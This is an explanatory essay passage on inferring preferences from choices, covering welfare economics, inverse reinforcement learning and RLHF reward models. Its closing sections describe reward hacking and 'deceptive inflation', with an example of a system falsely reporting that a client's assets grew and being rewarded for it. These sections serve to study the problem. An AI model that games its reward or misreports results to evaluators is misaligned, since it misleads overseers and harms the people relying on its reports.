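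Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's earlier answers to survey questions about risky treatments don't fit expected utility theory. The doctor estimates how far those answers distorted probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, removes both effects, and acts on the preferences that remain. If the patient just misread the probabilities, this helps him. But if he really minded losing his sight more than he would have valued gaining it, the doctor has left something he cared about out of the decision.

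The objection does not affect the three repairs equally. Bernheim and Rangel's method does not require a hidden ranking. If SuperReasoner's choices depend on the display, P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, which is the conclusion Infante and colleagues think the economist should reach. The objection applies only if the economist discards choices to force a ranking. It does not undermine Köszegi and Rabin's coin example, because the chance of tails is a fact about the coin that Fiona could check. Infante and colleagues accept a similar case, in which households buy identical electricity or gas on a needlessly expensive tariff. It is reasonable to call that a mistake, because one tariff is cheaper whatever anyone thinks.

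Rubinstein and Salant's later paper is the most open to the objection that a person may have no single underlying ranking, because they assume one from the start. Their data can refute a particular hypothesis about how the ranking is distorted, but cannot show that the ranking exists. Someone who really likes option c more on Mondays and option a more on Fridays would make exactly the choices that Rubinstein and Salant attribute to satisficing.

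More radically, Robert Sugden gives up evaluating outcomes by a person's interests and ranks only the sets of options open to her, as Thoma (2020) explains. A canteen that offers both cake and fruit can then be better than one that offers only cake, even if no one knows which she "really" prefers. This approach does not require a hidden ranking of her preferences, but it cannot help the doctor, who has to pick one treatment.

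### Choice or measured wellbeing

When choices conflict, an economist might set them aside and measure people's wellbeing instead. Bernheim opposes this. He and Rangel argue that economists who separate the utility behind a person's choices from that person's "true" utility must either impose their own view of what is good for the person or find a way to measure the person's experience. They share other economists' doubts that such measurement is feasible. They also dislike the freedom that a measure of wellbeing gives the economist. She could use it to rank options against everything the person has ever chosen, whereas P* doesn't let her rank an option above one that the person has never turned down for it. A numerical measure also ranks every pair of options, even where the evidence is evenly divided.

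Measures of happiness can also conflict. Infante and colleagues point out that most data on happiness come from people's judgements of their own lives, and that these judgements depend on what people happen to be thinking about. People may give the weather too much weight when they rate their lives if a researcher has just asked them about it. Survey answers can therefore depend on wording, as choices can.

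Bernheim argues that welfare economists can defer to choice without claiming that it reveals some inner objective. A man who picks a hotel by going down a checklist may choose consistently without maximising anything, and P* still applies to him. *Behavioral welfare economics* gives three possible reasons for deferring to choice: that choices are good indicators of wellbeing, that a general policy of deference leads to better government, or that choice matters in itself.

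The last two are reasons to let the man book his hotel, but they aren't evidence that he will enjoy it. The first still needs the premises about aims, knowledge and judgement, which P* does not establish. It seems fairer to describe P* as a careful summary of what is consistent across a person's choices. An economist can use it alongside survey answers, much as a doctor choosing for the unconscious patient would want to know both what the patient used to choose and how similar patients felt after each treatment.

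People who make consistent and well-informed choices can still miss an improvement they all want if no one can bring it about alone. Rubinstein and Salant's 2008 chapter gives an abstract game with this structure, which can be applied to a messaging app that people use only because their friends do. Suppose two friends would each most like neither of them to have the app, would next prefer that both have it, and would least like only one of them to have it. If both have it now, neither will delete it alone.

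Each friend can decide only whether to delete the app from his own phone, so never deleting it shows only that he prefers having the app to being without it while the other still has it. An economist would find that keeping the app is unambiguously chosen, but this doesn't establish that a ban would harm the friends. The economist could ask each friend how much he would pay to have the app removed from both phones. His answer could be positive even if he would demand money to delete the app on his own.

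## Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward inferred from behaviour

A diner gets the dish he orders, but a driver who turns into a side street only changes where he will make his next choice. He may dislike the street but take it because it leads to a quiet road home. To infer what he wants, an observer has to consider where each turn leads as well as which turn he takes.

Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing a system might do, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. But programmers often can't write down the reward they want. Few good drivers, for example, could say exactly how they trade off speed, safety and courtesy. In IRL the programmer starts from a record of behaviour and looks for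 a reward function that would explain it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where researchers try to recover people's objectives from data, with a "control culture" in engineering, where engineers usually take the objective as given. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is also a way to infer objectives from data, but it is often used for control.

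### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

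A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. If V(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, then:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This is the Bellman equation. The quantity being maximised is called Q(s,a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

An agent lives in a world with two states, L and R, and can either stay or move. Both actions always succeed. Each period in R brings a reward of 1, each period in L brings 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in R forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From L, moving at once is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one period before moving is worth 8.1. The best policy is to move from L and stay in R.

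Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem: given everything except the reward, and an agent that behaves optimally, find the reward. They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, so that it forms a list R with one number per state, the condition is:

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

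Here P* contains the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, P_a contains those for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the agent's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those a would lead to.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy in any environment. Every action earns the agent the same reward, so whatever it does is optimal. With GARP, the assumption that a consumer always wants a little more of something avoids this difficulty.

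Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an agent that cares about nothing. Such an agent may do anything, so it may behave exactly like an agent that cares about something. An algorithm that identified the first agent correctly would then get the second wrong. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to be correct only about agents that care about something.

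Larger samples don't remove the ambiguity. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) proves that with n states and k actions, its method needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples to find a reward function that generates an optimal policy. This guarantees a reward that would produce the behaviour, but that reward may not be the agent's own.

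Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb, not evidence about the agent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relay the objection that it assumes the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

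### Choice with a random part

Even a driver with settled tastes doesn't take the same route every day, whereas an optimal policy usually specifies a single action in each state. Economists already had a way to allow for such variation. In Daniel McFadden's random utility model of 1973, option a is worth v(a) + ε(a) to the chooser. The observer can model v(a), but only the chooser knows ε(a), which might be higher for the bus because he has just seen a friend at the stop.

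Suppose that the ε terms are independent and that the probability that any one of them is below x is exp(−e^(−x/σ)). This is a Gumbel distribution, and σ measures how spread out it is. The chooser picks a if its total value is some number x and every other total is below x. Let S be the sum of e^(v(b)/σ) over all options b. Multiplying the density for a by the probabilities for the others gives:

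(1/σ) e^(v(a)/σ) e^(−x/σ) exp(−S e^(−x/σ)).

Integrating this over all values of x gives the probability that he chooses a:

P(a) = e^(v(a)/σ) / S.

Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it softmax. Its two-option form is the usual basis for learning from pairwise comparisons. If a commuter values the train at 2 and the bus at 1, she takes the train 73 per cent of the time when σ is 1, 88 per cent when σ is 0.5, and 55 per cent when σ is 5. Doubling σ and both values changes none of these percentages, so an observer cannot infer the absolute strength of her tastes from her choices.

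In 1987 John Rust extended the model to sequences of choices, such as a maintenance manager's monthly decisions about whether to replace a bus engine. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice. The formula stays the same except that Q(s,a) replaces v(a), and the value of reaching a state becomes:

V(s) = σ log Σ e^(Q(s,a)/σ).

This is the value the agent expects from the best available action before learning that period's ε terms. The manager always chooses the best action given everything he knows. His choices look random only to an observer who lacks some of his information, such as the sound of the engine.

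### Maximum entropy and the economists' model

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached almost the same model in 2008 from a different starting point. An observer of taxi drivers might record features of each trip, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many policies would produce the same average features as the drivers' trips. Maximum-entropy IRL selects the most random of these policies, on the principle that one should not assume more structure than the data require. Entropy, the measure of randomness, is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

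The solution is again the softmax formula, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes the policy they imply, working backwards from later states to earlier ones. It then simulates trips under that policy and compares their features with those of the real trips. If the real drivers average six miles of motorway per trip and the simulated ones average four, it raises the weight on motorways and repeats the process. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart's model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the Pittsburgh taxi routes he had held back for testing.

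Rawat and Rust show that a later version of this method, which counts the randomness in the agent's choices but not in the world, gives the same choice probabilities as Rust's model with Gumbel shocks. In Rust's model, choices look random because people respond to circumstances that the observer can't see, but in the entropy version, the agent acts as if it valued randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats departures from the best action as mistakes.

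This doesn't affect forecasts from one-off choices, but it can reverse a conclusion about welfare. Suppose the commuter takes the train 73 per cent of the time, and the city is thinking of abolishing her bus. The table gives the average value to her of each trip when σ is 1, assuming she aims at her own good.

| Why she sometimes takes the bus | Train and bus | Train only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the observer can't see | 2.31 | 2.00 |
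| Mistakes | 1.73 | 2.00 |

If she has hidden reasons, the bus is the better choice on the days she takes it, and losing it makes her worse off by 0.31 per trip. If she takes it by mistake, losing it makes her better off by 0.27. The city cannot determine which calculation to use from the record of trips, even with a model that fits it perfectly, because the record is consistent with both.

### Afriat's theorem applied to a radar

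Krishnamurthy connects IRL with revealed preference theory more directly, by using Afriat's construction as the algorithm. His main example is a radar that adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking. An opponent flies a drone near it, varies the drone's manoeuvres, and records the radar's responses. The manoeuvres serve as prices and the responses as quantities bought. If the responses satisfy GARP, the opponent can calculate a set of utility functions that fit them and use these functions to predict what the radar will do next.

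One advantage over Ng and Russell's method is that the opponent tests whether the radar is maximising anything before inferring what it maximises. The opponent also chooses the manoeuvres, much as an experimenter chooses budget lines, instead of relying on behaviour that happens to occur. But the basic method treats each response as a separate choice under a budget, so it doesn't account for a driver who takes an unpleasant street to reach a pleasant one.

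Krishnamurthy also considers how to design a radar that hides its utility function from such an opponent. If the design succeeds, the radar's responses will be poor evidence of what its designers built it to do, even if those responses pass every test of consistency. If the opponent does infer the right function, it need not make any claim about welfare, since nobody supposes that the radar is better off for tracking the drone well.

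### Two rewards for the same behaviour

Some wrong rewards fit a driver's behaviour just as well as a zero reward does, but are harder to reject because they look sensible.

In the world with states L and R, we add 0.9h(next state) − h(current state) to the reward for each action, where h(L) and h(R) can be any two numbers. The table uses h(L) = 0 and h(R) = 10.

| State and action | First reward | Amount added | Second reward |
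|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, move | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| R, stay | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| R, move | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that an addition of this kind never changes the best policy. In the first period it adds 0.9h(s₁) − h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s₁ the next one. In the second period it adds 0.9h(s₂) − h(s₁), which becomes 0.81h(s₂) − 0.9h(s₁) after discounting. The h(s₁) terms cancel, as do the matching terms in later periods, leaving only −h(s₀). The addition therefore changes every policy's total reward from a given starting state by the same amount.

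Under the second reward, moving from L is still worth 9 and waiting a period is worth 8.1. Staying in R is worth 0, and leaving for one period is worth −0.9. The better action in each state is worth 0.9 more than the other, as under the first reward. An agent that follows the softmax rule would also behave the same way under both rewards, because the addition leaves the differences in value between its actions unchanged.

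Now suppose that the rules in L change, so that moving fails and staying leads to R. An agent with the first reward should stay, which is worth 9. An agent with the second should keep trying to move, because each attempt gives a reward of 9 and trying forever is worth 90, while staying is worth at most 64.8. A robot that had learned the second reward would therefore never reach R, which was all the demonstrator wanted.

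This happens because the second reward assigns the 9 to the *action* of moving from L. If the robot had assigned it to *arriving* in R, staying would have earned the 9 after the rules changed, and the two rewards would still agree. But in the original world the agent arrived in R whenever it moved from L, so its behaviour could not show whether to assign the 9 to moving or to arriving.

Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns a reward from city traffic and then drives in the country, where other traffic behaves differently. They also describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine with a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained to imitate an expert failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Fu, Luo and Levine's method tries to separate the reward from the added term in h, and an ant given the reward that the method learned developed a new way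 to crawl.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

If an observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities as well as σ, γ and the transition probabilities, the reward functions that fit are the true one and every function that differs from it by an addition of this kind. The observer can't narrow them further because, with |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find but only |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, which leaves one unknown for each state. In the example, the unknowns are h(L) and h(R).

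One solution is an anchor, an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Suppose she knows that staying in L has reward 0 and moving from R has reward 1. Every reward function that fits the behaviour assigns 0.9h(L) − h(L), or −0.1h(L), to staying in L. This must equal 0, so h(L) is 0. Each also assigns 1 + 0.9h(L) − h(R) to moving from R. This must equal 1, so h(R) is 0 too, which leaves only the first reward function.

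However, the anchor must be correct. If she wrongly thinks that moving from R has a reward of −9, the same equations give h(R) = 10 and she infers the second reward. Her model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, so she can't use the fit to check the anchor.

In a 2026 study of readers of serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust discuss, Lee, Sudhir and Wang used as their anchor the assumption that a reader who gives up on a series gets a payoff of zero from it from then on. This is plausible, and it lets them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from the hope of better ones. But a reader who stops at a cliffhanger may be more annoyed than one who stops after a dull chapter, in which case zero would be the wrong anchor for some episodes.

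A second solution is to watch the agent under different rules. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant. Suppose the observer sees the agent both before and after the rules in L change. Let h be the addition that fits the first world and k the one that fits the second. Both must give the same reward table. Since the rules in R are the same in both worlds, k must equal h. The reward for staying in L is then the same in both worlds only if 0.9h(L) − h(L) = 0.9h(R) − h(L), so h(L) = h(R). The only remaining uncertainty is a single amount added to every reward.

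Adding the same amount to the reward in every state doesn't affect which action is best, so rewards of −99 in state R and −100 in state L lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 0. But that amount would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the agent's life was going well.

Fu and colleagues obtained a guarantee for their method by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the outcome of each action is certain. In the example, the first assumption excludes the second reward, which differs between staying and moving in L. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that has to reach a target but poor for a driver who cares how hard he brakes on the way.

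Some predictions don't require a unique reward. If the agent incurs a penalty of 2 for every period it spends in R, and the original rules still apply, the prediction under both rewards is that it will leave R and then stay in L. The penalty lowers both rewards by the same amount, so they still differ only by an addition that doesn't affect behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that important classes of prediction also don't require a unique reward.

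Comparing environments also assumes that the agent knows the rules have changed. If it hasn't noticed that moving from L now fails, it will keep trying, and an observer who overlooks this false belief will infer that it likes moving. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. When the reward is obvious, an observer can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving, and used their serves to infer the players' beliefs about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' mistakes.

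### Separating what people want from how they fail

People also make systematic mistakes, such as planning too few moves ahead or giving too much weight to the present. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model such behaviour with two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner". The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. An observer can see only the policy, so any combination of reward and planner that produces it fits the evidence.

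For every reward function, there is a planner that would produce the observed policy from it. The table gives four explanations of an agent that moves from L and stays in R.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 in R, 0 in L | Follows the best policy |
| 0 everywhere | Follows this policy whatever the reward |
| 1 for moving from L and for staying in R, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the largest immediate reward |
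| −1 in R, 0 in L | Follows the worst policy |

Observing the agent in new environments may not help. An agent that wants to avoid R but always follows the worst policy for doing so will behave the same way in any environment as an agent that wants R and always follows the best policy for getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, the usual scientific remedy for contrived ones, doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any combination of reward and planner that fits can be used to calculate the policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into the explanation in the second or third row of the table, so neither can be much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the fourth row, also adds very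 little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue that a realistic account of a human would be more complex than these contrived ones. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to quantify countless effects like this. The argument is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture.

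Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the true explanation and its reverse are about equally simple, simplicity gives no reason to think that a person wants what she pursues rather than the opposite. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character long. But the result holds in any language that can express these reversals briefly, which includes any normal one.

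They also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about how much a machine could lose by not knowing the reward. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that a machine would usually do so badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply what ought to be. The comparison is only partly right. What a woman wants is a fact about her, so inferring it from her behaviour means inferring one fact from another. This is difficult because several different facts would explain the same behaviour. Hume's point applies more clearly to the further claim that someone ought to give her what she wants. It may also apply to the planner, because calling a choice a mistake can involve a judgement about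 what she had reason to do.

### Modest assumptions about error

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. When a driver brakes for pedestrians, for example, observers conclude that she wants to avoid them, not that she is trying to hit them and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest.

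The softmax rule is one such assumption, but it allows only for random error. When the man who plans to go running stays in bed instead, an observer who treats all his mistakes as random will conclude that he strongly prefers bed. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, including a tendency to give too much weight to the present, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Their method requires the observer to suspect the right bias in advance.

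*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the observer to state only the largest amount by which each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of optimal. The observer then keeps every reward function consistent with this limit.

In the world of L and R, suppose the reward is 1 in L and 0 in R. An agent that starts in L and moves to R collects a total of 1, when it could have collected 10 by staying. An observer who knows that the agent's total is within 5 of the maximum can therefore exclude this reward. But the observer cannot exclude a reward of zero everywhere, under which no behaviour falls short, or a reward of 0.1 in L and 0 in R, under which the agent loses only 0.9 by moving. To infer that the agent likes R, the observer must also fix the scale of the rewards.

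*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses inattention in demonstrations. A woman teaching a robot to carry coffee by guiding its arm might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and happen to pass it over her laptop. Standard IRL would treat this as evidence that she doesn't mind coffee above the laptop. The paper's method has the robot ask for new demonstrations that attend to the neglected feature. It then assumes that both sets of demonstrations come from the same reward but with different levels of care. The researchers set those levels using simulated human feedback, so they had yet to establish how well the assumption describes real people.

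A third approach is to learn the pattern of errors from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on demonstrations whose rewards are known, so that it can infer the rewards behind new demonstrations with similar flaws. Researchers do not have to specify the bias in advance. An experimenter can create such examples by paying participants according to a fixed formula, but no comparable examples exist for most everyday behaviour.

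The same paper cites a 2023 result showing that when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. A slight error in modelling how a driver steers may therefore lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what he wants, which is a reason to be less confident in modest assumptions.

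None of these methods contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because each adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. How far an observer can trust the inferred reward depends on how good that information is. Assuming a limit on a person's errors is much easier to defend for an experienced driver on a familiar road than for someone choosing a pension for the first time.

### Imitating a driver and working for one

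Many uses of IRL don't require a judgment about anyone's welfare. For example, a self-driving car can use IRL to predict whether the driver in the next lane will cut in, and this doesn't require judging whether cutting in is good for that driver.

A learner can imitate a driver without knowing the driver's true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let μ_E be the expert's expected discounted total of each feature, μ the learner's, and w the expert's unknown weights. The expert's and learner's expected rewards then differ by w·(μ_E − μ), which is zero for any weights if the learner matches the expert's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore comes close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own reward, although it may never recover that reward.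 If the expert tailgates, the learner will tailgate too, and this counts as success because the method aims only to match the expert.

Recommendations are harder to classify. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and that its recommendations improved "global route quality" by 16 to 24 per cent. This is a claim about prediction if a better route means one that travellers are more likely to take. If "better" means better for the travellers, the claim also assumes that they usually choose well between routes, a fairly safe assumption for people who drive the same roads every week.

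Economists who use dynamic discrete choice often make the welfare claim openly. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and concluded that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would improve the welfare of most citizens. Their model could forecast which cars people would buy without any assumption about what is good for them, but the conclusion about welfare also depends on the premises about aims, knowledge and judgement.

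The step to welfare matters most when a machine acts on the inferred reward for the person's sake. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what she does, so she has a reason to act informatively, for example by giving a cyclist more room than usual to show the robot that she cares about cyclists.

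Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to her wanting the motorway and 40 per cent to her wanting the coast road. The right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. Taking the motorway has an expected value of 6. Asking her first is worth 9, because she gets the road she wants but loses 1 to the interruption. The robot therefore asks, because it is trying to maximise her reward and is uncertain what that reward is. Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that designers should build AI systems in general on this principle.

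This improves on a machine that is certain of a mistaken objective, but the person in the game is idealised. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and Fisac, 2018) speeds up the calculation by using the fact that the human is a "full information agent", who knows the reward parameters that the robot has to learn. A real person may not know which road she would enjoy more, and if she doesn't, 9 is too high a value for asking her.

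A robot that had learned exactly what a person wants could still fail to make her life go better. Suppose a nurse volunteers to work on Christmas Day, although she would have a better day at home. A scheduling assistant that serves her preferences will offer her the same shift next year.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the games are meant to satisfy people's preferences, including unselfish ones, rather than to promote their welfare. This avoids the mistake about the nurse, but the defender can then no longer claim that the robot benefits the person it serves, unless the designer adds the premises about her aims, knowledge and judgement. The defender could also appeal to respect for her choices, though this is a stronger justification for a robot that asks before acting than for one that predicts her answer and acts on it.

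The commuter who took a better-paid job and regretted the extra driving within a month would be a hard case for such a robot. If it treated her decision as nearly optimal, it would infer that she minds driving very little and look for jobs even further away. To do better, it would also have to treat her complaints about the traffic as evidence, and its designers would have to decide how much weight to give those complaints against her choice.

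## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs someone to demonstrate the task, but people often want machines to do things that people can't do well themselves. Someone who couldn't write a clear summary of a medical paper may still be able to tell which of two summaries is clearer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains systems on such judgements. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it has become the main way to align large language models, or get them to behave as people intend.

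Ouyang and colleagues set out the standard procedure in 2022. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on a small set of good replies. The model then writes several replies to the same request, and people compare them two at a time and choose the better one. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any reply a score. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

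Each comparison is choice data from a menu of two replies. But the evaluator is answering a question about the replies, whereas a shopper who picks a loaf of bread receives the bread.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that an evaluator picks A is:

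P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the softmax rule for two options, with σ set to 1. Solving it for the scores gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If evaluators pick A over B 80 per cent of the time, the gap between their rewards is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training finds this gap by making the observed choices as probable as possible. For 100 votes, a gap of 3 would make the 80 votes for A more probable, but the 20 votes for B so improbable that the overall fit would be worse.

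As with rewards inferred from behaviour, adding the same amount to both replies' scores doesn't change which one the model predicts evaluators will prefer, so the comparisons determine only the difference between the scores, not whether either reply is good. Because evaluators compare replies to the same request, a developer could also add 50 to the score of every reply about tax, but not to replies about bereavement, without changing any prediction. If a tax reply scores higher than a bereavement reply, it therefore doesn't follow that the tax reply helped its reader more.

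The model also assumes that score gaps add up. If people pick A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C must be 2 ln 4, so people should pick A over C about 94 per cent of the time. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, no scores fit all three results. This is a stronger requirement than GARP, which doesn't constrain percentages.

The gap between two replies' scores measures how reliably people pick one over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose two replies differ only in an ugly spelling mistake, and 95 per cent of evaluators pick the clean one, so the gap is 2.94. Two other replies give different doses of a medicine, and only 60 per cent of evaluators recognise the safe one. That gap is 0.41, though the difference may matter far more to a patient.

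### From scores to behaviour

A reward model is least reliable for replies unlike those that people compared. A language model trained only to raise its score will find odd replies that the reward model overrates, which engineers call reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the replies have shifted. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to:

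its starting probability × e^(score/λ).

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and A's score is higher by ln 4. The table shows how often it gives A after training.

| λ | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the model gives answer A as often as evaluators pick it. With a weaker penalty, the model gives A to almost everyone, even though one evaluator in five does not prefer it.

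In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the score. If λ is known, the change in a reply's probability during training reveals its score, apart from an amount that is the same for every reply to that request. This amount cancels in a comparison:

r(A) − r(B) = λ [ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B / old probability of B)].

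The developer replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with the right-hand side, then adjusts the language model until the formula predicts the comparisons. If λ is 0.5 and the replies start out equally likely, the model must become 16 times as likely to give A as B to match an 80 per cent preference for A. It then gives A in 94 per cent of the cases where it gives either reply, the same figure as in the table.

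DPO is simpler to run but makes the same assumption about how evaluators choose. Doubts about what the score measures therefore apply to DPO too, although it never calculates a score separately.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

Engineers call the winning reply "preferred". That word has already caused confusion in the argument from choice to welfare, and it can mislead here too, because an evaluator's choice needn't express a wish of her own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes such choices as judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". In one project, evaluators judged how well a simulated robot achieved its goal, and in another, how well a reply followed instructions. A vegetarian can correctly judge one beef stew recipe to be better than another without wanting to eat either.

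The premise that the chooser was aiming at her own good is therefore false by design. This is reasonable, since an evaluator who marked down every meat recipe because of her own tastes would be doing her job badly. As a result, the score measures how well a reply meets the developer's instructions, as the evaluator understands them. If she is told to reward thoroughness, she may pick a six-page reply that the person who asked would never finish.

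Evaluators also know little about the person they are judging for. A request for a 1,200-calorie diet might come from someone whose doctor has advised it or from someone with an eating disorder. The comparison gives each reply a single score, even though the better reply for one of these people could harm the other.

### Rewarding an answer that only looks right

An evaluator who wants to pick the better reply can still be wrong about which one is better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. The paper models evaluators who see only part of what happened, and proves that training on their feedback can produce what it calls deceptive inflation, in which a system makes its performance look better than it is. It also cites earlier work in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement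 of a simulated robot hand.

Suppose the system has lost £500 and can report either the loss or a gain of £500. An evaluator who sees only the reports and wants the client to have more money will favour the second. Training will then make false reports more common.

An evaluator who suspects that a reported gain is false will still favour it over a reported loss unless she is certain. If she thinks that half of all reported gains are really losses of £500, a reported gain is still worth £0 to the client on average, while a reported loss is worth −£500. To reward the honest report, she must either see the bank statement or judge the system on its honesty instead of its apparent results, and judging its honesty also requires some way to check.

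Training on comparisons gives a language model an incentive to produce mistaken beliefs in its evaluators, whereas Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado by accident. The model will move towards whatever evaluators approve of, including errors they can't detect. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites two 2024 studies that found this kind of behaviour when evaluators had limited time or saw only part of the evidence.

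### Pooling different people's comparisons

Developers almost always combine comparisons from many people, which raises a problem even when everyone judges accurately and for themselves. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from reply A rather than B, and 40 would each gain 10 from B rather than A. A wins by 60 votes to 40 and scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though its total benefit is 60 units and B's is 400.

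Errors in people's choices can improve the result. If these people follow the softmax rule, each of the 60 picks A only 73 per cent of the time, because the difference matters little to them, while the other 40 almost always pick B. B then gets the higher score, with about 56 votes to A's 44. But if A were worth 3 to each of its supporters, they would pick it 95 per cent of the time and it would win with 57 votes, even though B's total benefit would still be larger, at 400 to 180.

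With more than two replies, the ranking of any two also depends on which others are included. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled training is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone compares every pair once. B ranks first because it wins 140 comparisons to A's 120, but if C were removed, A would rank first by 60 to 40.

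| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

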